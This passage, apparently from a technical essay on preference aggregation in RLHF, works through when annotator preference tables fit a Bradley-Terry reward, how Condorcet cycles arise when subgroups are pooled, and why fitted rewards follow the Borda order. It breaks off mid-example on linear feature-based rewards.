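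Si also takes a real case from an experiment on snacks. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. Under strong transitivity, the last figure would be at least 84%. It might seem that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, but four groups with fixed rankings also explain the numbers exactly:

| Ranking | Share of people |
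|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Most people in these groups prefer KitKat to M&M's, but many like fruit better than either. We can't tell from the three shares which explanation is right.

### A reward that only has to match the majority

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent a group's preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle. This seems to contradict the cycle-sum theorem, but they use a much weaker idea of representation. In their definition, a reward captures the preferences if r(A) > r(B) whenever more than half the group prefers A to B. The sizes of the gaps don't matter. Their theorem, which assumes that no pair is tied,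 is then:

*A reward that agrees with the majority on every pair exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.*

One direction is the earlier argument that a reward can't fall at every step around a Condorcet cycle.

For the other direction, we build a list in which each option beats the next by a majority. We start with one option and add the others one at a time, putting each new option just before the first option on the list that it beats, or at the end if it beats none. The new option beats nothing above it, and there are no ties, so the option directly above it, if there is one, must beat it. Each option therefore still beats the next. In the finished list, no option can beat one higher up, because that win and the chain of wins from the higher option down to the lower one would form a cycle. Every option therefore beats everything below it, and any numbers that decrease down the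 list work as a reward.

Liu and colleagues also show that we only need to look for cycles of three. Suppose a shortest cycle has more than three options. Let A be one of them, B the next option in the cycle, which A beats, and Z the previous one, which beats A. If Z beat B, we could leave out A and get a shorter cycle. So B beats Z, and A, B and Z form a cycle of three, which is shorter than the cycle we started with.

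Checking only three options at a time for cycles can fail when there are ties. Suppose four people rank four options A-B-C-D, D-A-B-C, C-D-A-B and B-C-D-A. Three of the four people prefer A to B, three prefer B to C, three prefer C to D, and three prefer D to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. But A ties with C and B ties with D, so no three options form a cycle.

Because the definition is weak, the negative half of the theorem is strong. If a group has a Condorcet cycle, no reward can rank every pair the way the majority does, whatever the link. The positive half is much weaker. For the shares 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 capture the preferences in this sense, and so do rewards of 100, 1 and 0. The two sets would lead to very different policies, since RLHF depends on the gaps between rewards as well as their order. Liu and colleagues mention that Bradley-Terry is only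 one special case of the rewards they consider, so the absence of cycles doesn't imply that Bradley-Terry fits.

### Shares that a mix of rankings can produce

We can also ask which tables could come from people who each have a fixed ranking. Consider the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Nobody with a consistent ranking can agree with all three, since that would be a cycle, and nobody can reject all three, since that would be a cycle in the other direction. Each person therefore agrees with one or two of them. Averaging over the group gives

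1 ≤ p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2.

The upper bound is the triangle inequality for mixtures of rankings. The lower bound is the same inequality for the reverse loop.

Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C. The majorities are transitive, but no mix of rankings can produce these shares. The shares preferring A to B, B to C and C to A sum to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, which exceeds the limit of 2 for any mix of rankings. If everyone had a ranking, at most 10% would put B above A and at most 10% would put C above B, so at least 80% would rank the options A-B-C. At least 80% would then prefer A to C, but only 60% do.

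The Condorcet example has shares of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and its sum is exactly 2, the highest value allowed. It therefore satisfies the triangle inequality, which 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 violate, even though its majorities form a cycle. Si uses the same two examples to show that neither weak transitivity nor the triangle inequality implies the other. For three options, moderate transitivity guarantees the triangle inequality, so a table can meet just one of the two conditions only if it fails moderate transitivity.

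Even if each person has their own reward and chooses randomly by the Bradley-Terry formula, the group can't produce 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. Each person's table satisfies the triangle inequality, so the average does too. An explanation has to involve something else, such as people who find A and C unusually hard to compare or who use different criteria for different pairs.

By contrast, every embeddable table could come from people with fixed rankings. Liu and colleagues use the Luce model, a standard way to generate such rankings. The model draws each person's favorite with probabilities proportional to the options' weights, then draws their second choice from the remaining options in the same way, and so on until none are left. For any two options, the odds that A comes before B are w(A) to w(B), exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model. A perfect Bradley-Terry fit is therefore no evidence that individuals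 choose randomly.

For three options, the two bounds are also sufficient, so every table within them comes from some mix of rankings. Si finds by computation that checking all triples is still enough for four and five options. With more options, further inequalities are needed, and nobody has a complete list for every number of options.

Preferences can also fit a single reward without fitting any mix of rankings, if the link is unusual enough. Si gives an example with seven options in a row. The group splits almost evenly between options one or two places apart, but almost everyone prefers the earlier of two options at least three places apart. Rewards that fall in equal steps can match these shares as closely as we like if the link barely rises over the first two steps and then jumps. No mix of rankings can come close, because people who split almost evenly over options one or two places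 apart can't almost all agree about options three places apart.

### What each condition allows us to conclude

| Shares | Cycle sum | Bradley-Terry fits | Some link fits | A reward matches the majorities | A mix of rankings fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.75, 0.90 (patients) | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.841, 0.841, 0.977 | −0.42 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.65, 0.53, 0.62 (everyone pooled) | 0.25 | no | no | yes | yes |
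| 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | 1.29 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | 3.99 | no | no | yes | no |
| 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 (Condorcet) | 2.08 | no | no | no | yes |

We can't tell from the size of the cycle sum which condition fails. The shares 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 contain no cycle, but their cycle sum is almost twice that of the Condorcet example. The table that fits Thurstone's model has a cycle sum larger in absolute value than that of the pooled shares of patients and nurses, which fit no link function.

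When p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both 0.7, as before, Bradley-Terry fixes p(A,C) at 0.84, and Thurstone's model fixes it at 0.85. If a reward satisfies either model, we can use the sizes of the reward gaps as well as their order.

Under strong transitivity, we know only that p(A,C) is at least 0.7. This gives an order and some information about strengths, since preferences can't get weaker as options move further apart. It also means that if A ranks above B, then A does at least as well as B against every other option, so its Borda score, the average of its shares, is at least as high. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that ranking by such averages recovers the underlying order in these models. Shah and colleagues show that under strong transitivity we can estimate all the shares from noisy comparisons almost as accurately, in the worst case, as under Bradley-Terry.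 However, the method that achieves this searches through every possible order and is too slow to use with many options.

Weak transitivity requires only that p(A,C) be at least 0.5 when p(A,B) and p(B,C) are, so it gives only an order. Ranking options by their average share against the others, the Borda score, can contradict that order. If p(A,B) = 0.51, p(B,C) = 0.99 and p(A,C) = 0.51, a majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has a Borda score of 0.74 and A only 0.51. Shah and colleagues find that assuming weak or even moderate transitivity barely improves the worst-case accuracy of estimated shares over assuming nothing.

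If we know only that the group is a mix of people with fixed rankings, p(A,C) can be anywhere from 0.4 to 1, the two values given earlier, so we can't even tell whether the majority prefers A or C.

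## What happens when subgroups are pooled

The patients and the nurses each fit a reward of their own, but no reward fits the two groups together. Three claims about a population are easy to confuse here:

- Every subgroup's table is embeddable.
- All subgroups have the same reward.
- The pooled table is embeddable.

If all subgroups have the same reward and choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, their tables are identical, so averaging them gives the same embeddable table. If their rewards differ, the pooled table may not be embeddable even when every subgroup's table is. The pooled table can also be embeddable when the subgroups' tables are not.

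Work on diverse annotators often assumes only that every subgroup is embeddable. *MiCRo* (2025), a method for learning personalized preferences, and *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) both give each type of person a separate reward. In *MiCRo*, the mix of types can also change with the prompt.

### Pools with and without a reward

Suppose half of a population has weights of 9, 3 and 1 for A, B and C, like the patients, and the other half is indifferent, with shares of 0.5 on every pair. The pooled shares are 0.625 for A over B, 0.625 for B over C and 0.7 for A over C. There is no Condorcet cycle, and nobody disagrees about the order. But the odds of A over B and of B over C are both 5/3, so Bradley-Terry requires odds of 25/9, or about 2.78, for A over C, and the actual odds are 7/3, or about 2.33. The cycle sum is log(25/21), about 0.17, so the pool isn't embeddable.

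Pooling embeddable subgroups can also produce a Condorcet cycle. In the next population, three groups of equal size assign the weights 9, 3 and 1 to three options, with the order rotated from group to group.

| Weights of A, B and C | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 3, 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 1, 9, 3 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3, 1, 9 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Everyone | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.533 |

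This is Condorcet's example with randomness added. The majorities shrink from 67% to 53%, and the cycle sum falls from 2.08 to 0.40.

The groups don't have to be equal in size to produce a cycle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) shows that with fixed rankings, a cycle occurs whenever each of the three groups makes up less than half the population, so groups of 45%, 45% and 10% still produce one. The condition is stricter with the weights in the table. The share for A over B is 0.75 minus 0.65 times the size of the group that ranks B first, so it exceeds one half only if that group makes up less than 5/13 of the population, about 38%. The same limit applies to the other two groups.

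Suppose two groups of equal size have opposite tastes, with weights for A, B and C of 9, 3 and 1 in the first group and 1, 3 and 9 in the second. Then 90% of the first group prefer A to C and 90% of the second prefer C to A, but every pooled share is exactly 0.5. The pooled table is embeddable by a reward that gives all three options the same score, which shows none of the disagreement. The fit depends on the groups being exactly equal in size. If the first group makes up 60% of the population and the second 40%, the pooled shares preferring A to B, B to C and A to C become 0.55, 0.55 and 0.58, and the cycle sum is 0.08.

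An embeddable pool doesn't imply embeddable subgroups either. Suppose we divide the patients into two equal age groups. In both, 75% prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, but 95% of the younger patients and 85% of the older ones prefer A to C. The cycle sums are −0.75 for the younger group and 0.46 for the older one, so neither group fits a reward. The pooled shares are 75%, 75% and 90%, which fit a reward exactly. Whether a population's subgroups are embeddable therefore depends on how we divide it.

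Assuming that every subgroup is embeddable also does little to restrict the pooled table. Si derives a test for such populations by working out every table that averaging can produce. For three options, averages of embeddable tables fill the region where p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) lies strictly between 1 and 2, because a Bradley-Terry table can approximate any fixed ranking as closely as we like. That region contains two thirds of all possible tables.

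### Why an average of logistic curves isn't logistic

The logistic function flattens as the reward gap grows. In the half of the population with weights 9, 3 and 1, the gap between A and C is twice the gap between A and B, but the share preferring A rises only from 0.75 to 0.90. These shares exceed one half by 0.25 and 0.40. Pooling with the indifferent half reduces those amounts to 0.125 and 0.20, giving pooled shares of 0.625 and 0.70. On a single logistic curve, doubling the gap that gives 0.625 would raise the share to 0.735, because the curve is nearly straight in this range. The pooled share reaches only 0.70 because it retains the flattening from the decisive half.

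We can estimate the size of the misfit when reward gaps are small. Let x, y and z be one subgroup's gaps r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A), and let "mean" stand for the average over subgroups, weighted by size. For a small gap,

σ(x) ≈ 1/2 + x/4 − x³/48,

so the pooled share for A over B is about

1/2 + mean(x)/4 − mean(x³)/48.

A share of 1/2 + u has log-odds of about 4u + 16u³/3. Substituting the pooled share and dropping terms beyond the third power gives

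ℓ(A,B) ≈ mean(x) − [mean(x³) − mean(x)³]/12.

The leading term is the gap in the subgroups' average reward, and these gaps cancel around the loop. There is no squared term because the logistic function is symmetric about a gap of zero. To add up the cubic terms, note that x + y + z = 0, which makes x³ + y³ + z³ equal to 3xyz. The same identity holds for the three means. The result is

cycle sum ≈ [mean(x)·mean(y)·mean(z) − mean(xyz)]/4.

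Each term is a product of three reward gaps, so halving everyone's gaps divides the cycle sum by about eight. The exact values for two of the populations above show how quickly the misfit disappears as the gaps shrink. The first column gives the reward gap between neighboring options in the order of each subgroup that isn't indifferent.

| Gap | Share at that gap | Cycle sum, half indifferent | Cycle sum, three rotated groups |
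|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.028 | 0.072 |
| 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 1.27 |
| Fixed rankings | 1 | 1.10 | 2.08 |

The approximation is close in the upper rows and too high in the lower ones. For the half-indifferent population, it gives 0.031 instead of the true 0.028 at a gap of 0.55, and 0.25 instead of 0.17 at a gap of 1.10.

So disagreement does little harm when it is mild but a lot when it is strong. We would need about 1,750 votes on each pair for the cycle sum of 0.17 to be two standard errors from zero, and about 62,000 for the sum of 0.028. But the rotated groups form a Condorcet cycle in every row of the table, however weak their preferences. At a gap of 0.27, the majorities are 50.08% to 49.92%. A reward can match those shares almost perfectly, but it still can't rank the options in agreement with every majority.

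### When pooling is safe

Pooling preserves the fit when every subgroup has the same reward and chooses by the same formula. Agreeing on the order of the options and the relative sizes of the gaps between their rewards isn't enough. Suppose half the people give three options weights of 9, 3 and 1, and the other half give them weights of 81, 9 and 1. The second half's reward is double the first's, so both halves agree on the order and relative gaps, but the second half chooses the higher-reward option more often. The pool's cycle sum is 0.28 rather than zero, so no single Bradley-Terry reward fits it.

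A different link function fits this case. Suppose each subgroup's reward is a common reward r multiplied by a factor s that reflects how decisive the subgroup is, with s = 0 for indifferent people. The pooled share then depends only on the gap d in r, and it rises with d. The average of the curves σ(s·d) is therefore a link function that fits the pool exactly. Differences in decisiveness rule out only the logistic link, but differences in taste can rule out every link, as they do for the patients and nurses.

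Pooling embeddable subgroups is also harmless if the comparisons contain no loop, as with only two options.

The remaining method is to average the subgroups' log-odds instead of their shares. Each subgroup's log-odds are differences in its own reward, so the averaged log-odds are differences in the weighted average of the subgroups' rewards. The averaged table therefore fits a single reward, which is that weighted average. The calculation below uses the patients and nurses, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

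| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' reward | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Nurses' reward | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Weighted average | 1.32 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The average reward implies shares of 0.66 for A over B, 0.53 for B over C and 0.68 for A over C. The first two are close to the pooled shares of 0.65 and 0.53. But the pooled share for A over C is only 0.62, so the consistent table no longer matches the share of people who prefer each option.

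Averaging the subgroups' log-odds requires a table for each subgroup, and most preference datasets don't record who belongs to which subgroup. It also gives extra influence to subgroups that are nearly unanimous. Suppose all but one in a million members of a 10% minority prefer A to B, and only 25% of everyone else does. The pooled share for A is 0.325, but the averaged log-odds are 0.39, which corresponds to a share of 0.60, so the average favors A even though most people prefer B. If a subgroup is unanimous, the average isn't defined. And if the subgroups' tables aren't embeddable, averaging their log-odds also averages their cycle sums, so the result is embeddable only if those sums cancel.

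### How often majorities form a cycle

Social choice theorists have long asked how likely a Condorcet cycle is if people's rankings are random. Their standard assumption, known as impartial culture, is that each voter independently draws a ranking uniformly at random. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) studies the question under this assumption.

With three voters and three options, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. A cycle appears only if the voters hold the three rankings of Condorcet's example or the three reversed ones, in any order, which makes 12 combinations. The probability is 12/216 = 1/18, or 5.6%. With five voters it is 6.9%. For a very large number of voters, the three vote margins approximately follow a joint normal distribution. The covariances that Liu and colleagues calculate imply a correlation of −1/3 between any two margins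 taken around the loop, and the probability that all three have the same sign is

1/4 − (3/2π)·arcsin(1/3) = 0.088.

Liu and colleagues also simulated populations by drawing the proportions of the six rankings at random, rather than drawing individual voters. About 6% of these populations had a cycle.

These figures are well below the 1/4 probability of a cycle when three pairwise vote shares are picked independently at random, because consistent individuals rarely produce cyclic majorities. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) finds that under impartial culture, cycles become much more likely if every pairwise vote is nearly tied. Near such a tie, the joint normal distribution of the three vote margins is almost flat, so all eight combinations of pairwise winners are about equally likely. Two of the eight are cycles, so the probability of a cycle is again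 about 1/4.

More options make cycles more common. Without ties, a group with no Condorcet winner must have a cycle, so the probability of no winner is a lower bound on the probability of a cycle. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) shows that for 2k − 1 voters with random rankings, the chance that a winner exists falls in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/k) as the number of options n grows. With three voters, the chance is proportional to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many options makes a winner about a tenth as likely. Even when there is a winner, the other options can form a cycle. A reward can then identify the best option but can't match all the majority preferences among the rest.

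### The number of answers and the number of annotators

Liu and colleagues apply this kind of calculation to language models. They prove that with n answers to a prompt and at least three annotators, the probability of a Condorcet cycle is at least

1 − c₁·exp(−c₂·n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The quantity that grows is the number of answers, while the number of annotators stays fixed. Dong restates the theorem as a cycle becoming nearly certain "as the annotator pool grows", which is a different claim and a false one. With three answers and random rankings, enlarging the pool only raises the probability from 5.6% toward 8.8%.

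When three annotators rank answers at random, a majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. The proof divides the answers into non-overlapping triples. Each triple forms a cycle with probability 1/18, independently of the others, so the probability that none does is at most (17/18) raised to the number of triples. The probability of a cycle is therefore at least 43% for 30 answers and at least 95% for 159. The true probabilities are higher, because answers from different triples can also form cycles. The proof for four annotators uses groups of four answers instead, since four people can't produce strict majorities around a cycle of three.

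Liu and colleagues then replace random rankings with the Luce model and assume that all weights lie between two positive bounds. The constants depend on those bounds and on the number of annotators, and the guarantee becomes very weak. If the largest weight is nine times the smallest and there are three annotators, their formula guarantees a 50% chance of a cycle only at around 240 million answers. The true probability is again higher than the formula implies. For a single triple with weights 9, 3 and 1, three annotators form a cycle 0.8% of the time.

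Since Luce rankings produce Bradley-Terry shares, the population that the annotators come from is embeddable. The same is true of random rankings, where every underlying share is 0.5. The cycles in the theorem therefore come from asking a small panel about many answers, some of which are bound to be nearly tied, and not from any misfit between the population and a reward. For a fixed number of answers with different weights, the probability of a cycle falls to zero as the panel grows.

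This weakens Liu and colleagues' conclusion that a reward model will almost certainly fail to represent human preferences. No reward can agree with every majority of such a panel, but for most purposes a reward that agreed with the population would be better. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that annotators typically rank only a few answers. A conflict with a single reward lasts only if the population is like the three rotated groups, whose majorities form a cycle however many people we ask. The theorem doesn't establish how common such populations are.

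### Are random rankings realistic?

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) calls impartial culture highly unrealistic and cites an argument that this assumption makes Condorcet winners look rarer than they are. It also cites Gehrlein and Lepelley's survey of 37 empirical studies published between 1955 and 2009, which concluded that Condorcet's paradox is possible but probably not widespread. Those studies don't establish how common the paradox is for language models, which can produce far more answers to a prompt than an election has candidates.

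More realistic assumptions reduce the problem but do not remove it. The same paper reports a simulation by Brandt and Seedig in which 15 voters have spatial preferences, meaning that they prefer options closer to their own position, as is commonly assumed in political science. A Condorcet winner exists in 98% of cases with three options and 59% with fifty, so at least 41% of the groups with fifty options have a cycle. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* identifies a distribution of rankings under which a winner is much rarer than under random rankings. Liu and colleagues show that with Luce rankings, a winner becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows, even if just under half of a large panel has arbitrary preferences.

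Cycles disappear under the well-known assumption that preferences are single-peaked. This means the options can be arranged along a line so that each person has a favorite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Answer length might work this way, since people who want a short answer and people who want a long one would both prefer a medium answer to the opposite extreme.

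Call the short, medium and long answers A, B and C. Nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks B last, so everyone who prefers A to B must rank the answers A-B-C. If a majority prefers A to B, that same majority therefore prefers A to C. This rules out a cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The same argument, starting from the people who prefer C to B, rules out the reverse cycle. With no ties, a group without cycles of three answers has no cycles of four or more either, so there is always a majority order.

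Pooled preferences can have a majority order and still not fit a Bradley-Terry reward. Suppose 40% rank the answers A-B-C, 25% B-C-A and 35% C-B-A, which are all single-peaked rankings. The majority order is B, C, A, with shares of 0.65 for B over C, 0.60 for C over A and 0.60 for B over A. The log-odds cycle sum is 0.62, but Bradley-Terry requires zero. No other increasing link function fits either, because B would have to beat A by more than it beats C. The pool would fit Bradley-Terry if the 25% were split into about 15.3% B-A-C and 9.7% B-C-A, but single-peakedness does not make those proportions likely.

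Single-peaked rewards protect against cycles only if people always choose the option they rank higher. If people instead choose randomly, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, the group's pooled preferences can still form a cycle.

| Share of people | Weight of A (short) | Weight of B (medium) | Weight of C (long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 45% | 10 | 11 | 1,000 |
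| 25% | 10 | 1,000 | 11 |

The rewards in every row have a single peak and fall on either side of it. But the pooled shares are 0.51 for A over B, 0.55 for B over C and 0.58 for C over A, which is a Condorcet cycle. People who want a long answer barely distinguish between short and medium ones, so they choose the short answer in nearly half of their comparisons between the two. Those choices, together with the choices of people who want a short answer, give A its majority over B, although 70% of the population gives B a higher reward than A.

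## What reward learning returns when no reward fits

Training returns a reward even when a table isn't embeddable. For the pooled patients and nurses, that reward implies shares of 0.63, 0.51 and 0.64, close to the actual 0.65, 0.53 and 0.62. For other groups, training gives the highest reward to an answer that loses to another by a clear majority, and the result can depend on which pairs the developers compared most often.

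### The closest Bradley-Terry table

Suppose a share p of annotators prefer A to B and the model predicts a share q. The average loss for this pair is −p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q), which we can split into two parts:

[−p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p)] + [p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The first bracket depends only on how divided the annotators are, so training can't change it. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual and predicted shares, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that the loss for a whole dataset splits the same way, with each pair weighted by how often the dataset contains it. Minimizing the loss therefore means finding the Bradley-Terry table with the smallest average divergence from the annotators' shares.

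If the annotators' table is embeddable, the smallest divergence is zero and the fit reproduces the preference share for every pair they compared, however often they compared it. Otherwise, some divergence always remains, and how often they compared each pair determines which pairs the fit gets most wrong.

A best fit exists at finite rewards only if the data meet Ford's condition, and it is then unique up to an added constant.

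### One error, shared around the loop

For a single pair, the slope of the loss is the predicted share minus the actual share. At the best fit, changing one option's reward can't lower the loss, so the errors in that option's comparisons, weighted by how often each comparison occurs, must sum to zero.

With three equally frequent pairs, this determines the pattern of errors. A's two errors cancel, so the fit understates A over B by as much as it overstates A over C, and therefore understates C over A by the same amount. The same reasoning for B shows that the fit also understates B over C by that amount. We can therefore find the fit by subtracting the same number from all three shares around the loop, chosen so that the cycle sum becomes zero.

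| Table | A over B, B over C, C over A | Subtract | Fitted shares | Rewards of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients and nurses pooled | 0.65, 0.53, 0.38 | 0.020 | 0.63, 0.51, 0.36 | 0.57, 0.04, 0 |
| Thurstone's model | 0.841, 0.841, 0.023 | −0.008 | 0.849, 0.849, 0.031 | 3.45, 1.73, 0 |
| Condorcet's three groups | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.167 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 60% rank A-B-C, 40% B-C-A | 0.60, 1.00, 0.40 | 0.176 | 0.42, 0.82, 0.22 | 1.24, 1.55, 0 |

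Reward learning on the preferences of Condorcet's groups gives all three answers equal rewards. Changing the policy then can't raise the expected reward, so penalized training leaves the reference model unchanged, just as it would if everyone were indifferent between the answers. The poor fit shows slightly in the loss, which stops at 0.693 per comparison, while a model that predicted every share correctly would reach 0.637.

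If annotators compare A with B ten times as often as they compare the other pairs, an error on A over B counts ten times as much in the loss. The fit therefore moves that share only a tenth as far as the others. The fitted rewards are 0.29 for A, 0 for C and −0.29 for B. If the reference model writes the three answers equally often, the policy at β = 4 writes A about ten times as often as B.

The fitted ranking A-C-B contradicts two of the three majorities, since most people prefer B to C and C to A, while A-B-C would contradict only one. If annotators had held the same preferences but compared B with C ten times as often instead, the ranking would have been B-A-C.

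### Why the fitted order is the Borda order

The examples follow a general rule. Suppose a language model produces both answers in each comparison by drawing them independently from one distribution, and let D(Z) be the probability that a draw gives answer Z. The Borda score then weights each opponent by how often a draw gives it:

Borda(A) = Σ D(Z)·p(A,Z),

where the sum runs over all answers Z. A draw can produce the same answer twice, which counts as a tie, so p(A,A) = 1/2. The theorem, as Halpern and colleagues present it, is:

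*If every answer can have any reward and the loss has a finite minimum, the fitted rewards rank the answers in the order of their Borda scores.*

For the proof, take the slope of the loss with respect to A's reward. It is proportional to

D(A) · Σ D(Z)·[σ(r(A) − r(Z)) − p(A,Z)].

At the minimum this is zero, so

Borda(A) = Σ D(Z)·σ(r(A) − r(Z)).

The right-hand side is f(r(A)), where f(t) = Σ D(Z)·σ(t − r(Z)). The function f is the same for every answer, because D and the opponents' fitted rewards don't depend on which answer we are scoring. Since σ is increasing, f is too, so the fitted rewards rank the answers in the same order as their Borda scores.

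In the Condorcet example with unequal frequencies, A, B and C are drawn with probabilities 10/21, 10/21 and 1/21, so A is compared with B ten times as often as either is compared with C. The Borda scores are 0.57 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.43 for B, which gives the order A-C-B.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation that sets actual scores equal to predicted scores to Zermelo, and also find it in Bradley and Terry, Ford, Daniels and Jech. These earlier writers all assumed that a Bradley-Terry model had generated the shares, which makes the ranking unsurprising. Anderson and colleagues stated a close version of the theorem above in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF in 2024.

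Summaries of the theorem often leave out the condition on sampling. Dong, for example, writes that the Bradley-Terry loss induces a ranking equivalent to the Borda count. Without independent draws, an option's average share can be a poor guide to its fitted reward. Suppose options A, B and C have weights of 4, 3 and 1, and annotators compare A only with B and compare B with C ten times as often. A wins 57% of its comparisons and B wins 72%, because most of B's comparisons are with C, the weakest option. The fit still ranks A above B, since the A-B and B-C shares are embeddable and training recovers the weights. Developers meet the condition for each prompt if they draw both answers from the same model, but generally not if they pair a strong model's answers with a weak model's.

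### When the three orders agree

In an embeddable table, the reward, majority and Borda orders are the same. The majority and Borda orders agree even without a logistic link, as long as strong stochastic transitivity holds. The Thurstone table in the second row isn't embeddable, but its fitted order is correct and its fitted shares are off by less than one percentage point. Under independent sampling, the fitted order can contradict a majority only if some majority prefers A to B while B does better than A against another option.

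Reward learning can rank another option above the Condorcet winner. This happens when 60% of people rank the options A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A. A is the Condorcet winner because 60% prefer it to each of the others. But 40% prefer B to A and everyone prefers B to C, so B is preferred in 70% of its comparisons on average, and A in only 60%. Training gives B a reward about 0.31 higher than A's. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, the trained policy writes B 1.4 times as often as A at β = 1 and 3.4 times as often at β = 4.

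*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes the same group as five people choosing a favorite color. Three rank blue over red over green, and two rank red over green over blue. Red wins seven pairwise comparisons, blue six and green two, so training favors red even though three of the five people rank blue first. The paper calls this outcome counterintuitive.

If we remove C, which nobody ranks first, A gets a higher reward than B. If C stays, the Borda scores put A ahead of B when C makes up less than a fifth of the answers sampled from the model, and B ahead when it makes up more.

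Halpern and colleagues describe a practical version of this problem. Language models often produce the same answer in many phrasings, and each phrasing counts as a separate opponent. If a model writes five versions of C, beating C counts for more, and B's reward rises relative to A's. Halpern and colleagues cite a formal requirement from Procaccia and colleagues that adding a near-duplicate of an answer should barely change the rewards of unrelated answers. In an embeddable table, exact duplicates don't change these rewards, because an exact fit doesn't depend on how often each answer appears.

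### Is the Borda winner the wrong answer?

One can reasonably prefer B, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring broad acceptability and tending to select a compromise that no subgroup strongly objects to over an answer with a narrow majority. Someone building one assistant for everybody may want that kind of compromise.

The classic objection, which they also report, is that such a rule favors bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Borda also measures objection only indirectly, as the 60/40 group shows. A's supporters place B directly below A, while B's supporters place A two places below B, and Borda counts the larger distance as a stronger preference. But rankings don't measure strength of preference. B's supporters may only slightly prefer B to A, even though they rank C in between. The distance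 depends on how many answers fall between the two, and therefore on what the language model happened to write.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, check the rule against several requirements from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences. They consider RLHF without the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the policy always writes the answer with the highest Borda score. This rule is monotone, meaning that moving an answer up in people's rankings never makes the policy less likely to write it. It is also Pareto efficient, meaning that it never picks an answer if there is another that everyone prefers.

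It fails two requirements that Kim and colleagues themselves introduce. One is that the probability of each answer should be at least some fixed fraction of the share of people who rank it first. With two answers and a 51% majority, the unpenalized policy always writes the majority's choice, and if two people in a hundred change their minds, it switches completely to the other answer. The penalty makes this much less extreme. At β = 1, with a reference model that writes both answers equally often, the policy writes them 51% and 49% of the time.

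The other requirement limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. In the 60/40 example, A's supporters can claim to rank B last. The share preferring B to C then falls from 1 to 0.4, the Borda scores become 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, and the policy always writes A. So the policy writes the compromise, B, only if the majority reports its second choice honestly.

### Rewards that depend on features

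The Borda theorem assumes that each answer's reward can be set independently. Real reward models compute rewards from features of the text, so they can score answers nobody has compared. In the simplest case the reward is linear, a weighted sum of features such as length and accuracy. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies this case and notes that no linear reward rule can reproduce the Borda order in general.

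A ranking method is Pareto optimal if it ranks A above B whenever everyone prefers A to B. It is pairwise majority consistent if, whenever some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, it returns that ranking. Of these two requirements, the Borda order satisfies only Pareto optimality. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that linear rewards can violate both, even when annotators compare all pairs equally often.

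A violation of Pareto optimality may seem impossible, since nobody in the data ever disagrees about the pair. But consider four answers with these features:

| Answer | Length (hundreds of words) | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 |
| D | 11 | 50 |

Suppose 60% of people always prefer the longer answer, 40% always prefer the shorter one, and everyone chooses the more accurate of two equally long answers. Each person's choices follow a linear reward, with a weight of 1 or −1 per hundred words and 0.01 per point of accuracy. Everyone prefers A to B, which is equally long but less accurate. In each of the other five pairs, 60% of people prefer the longer answer.

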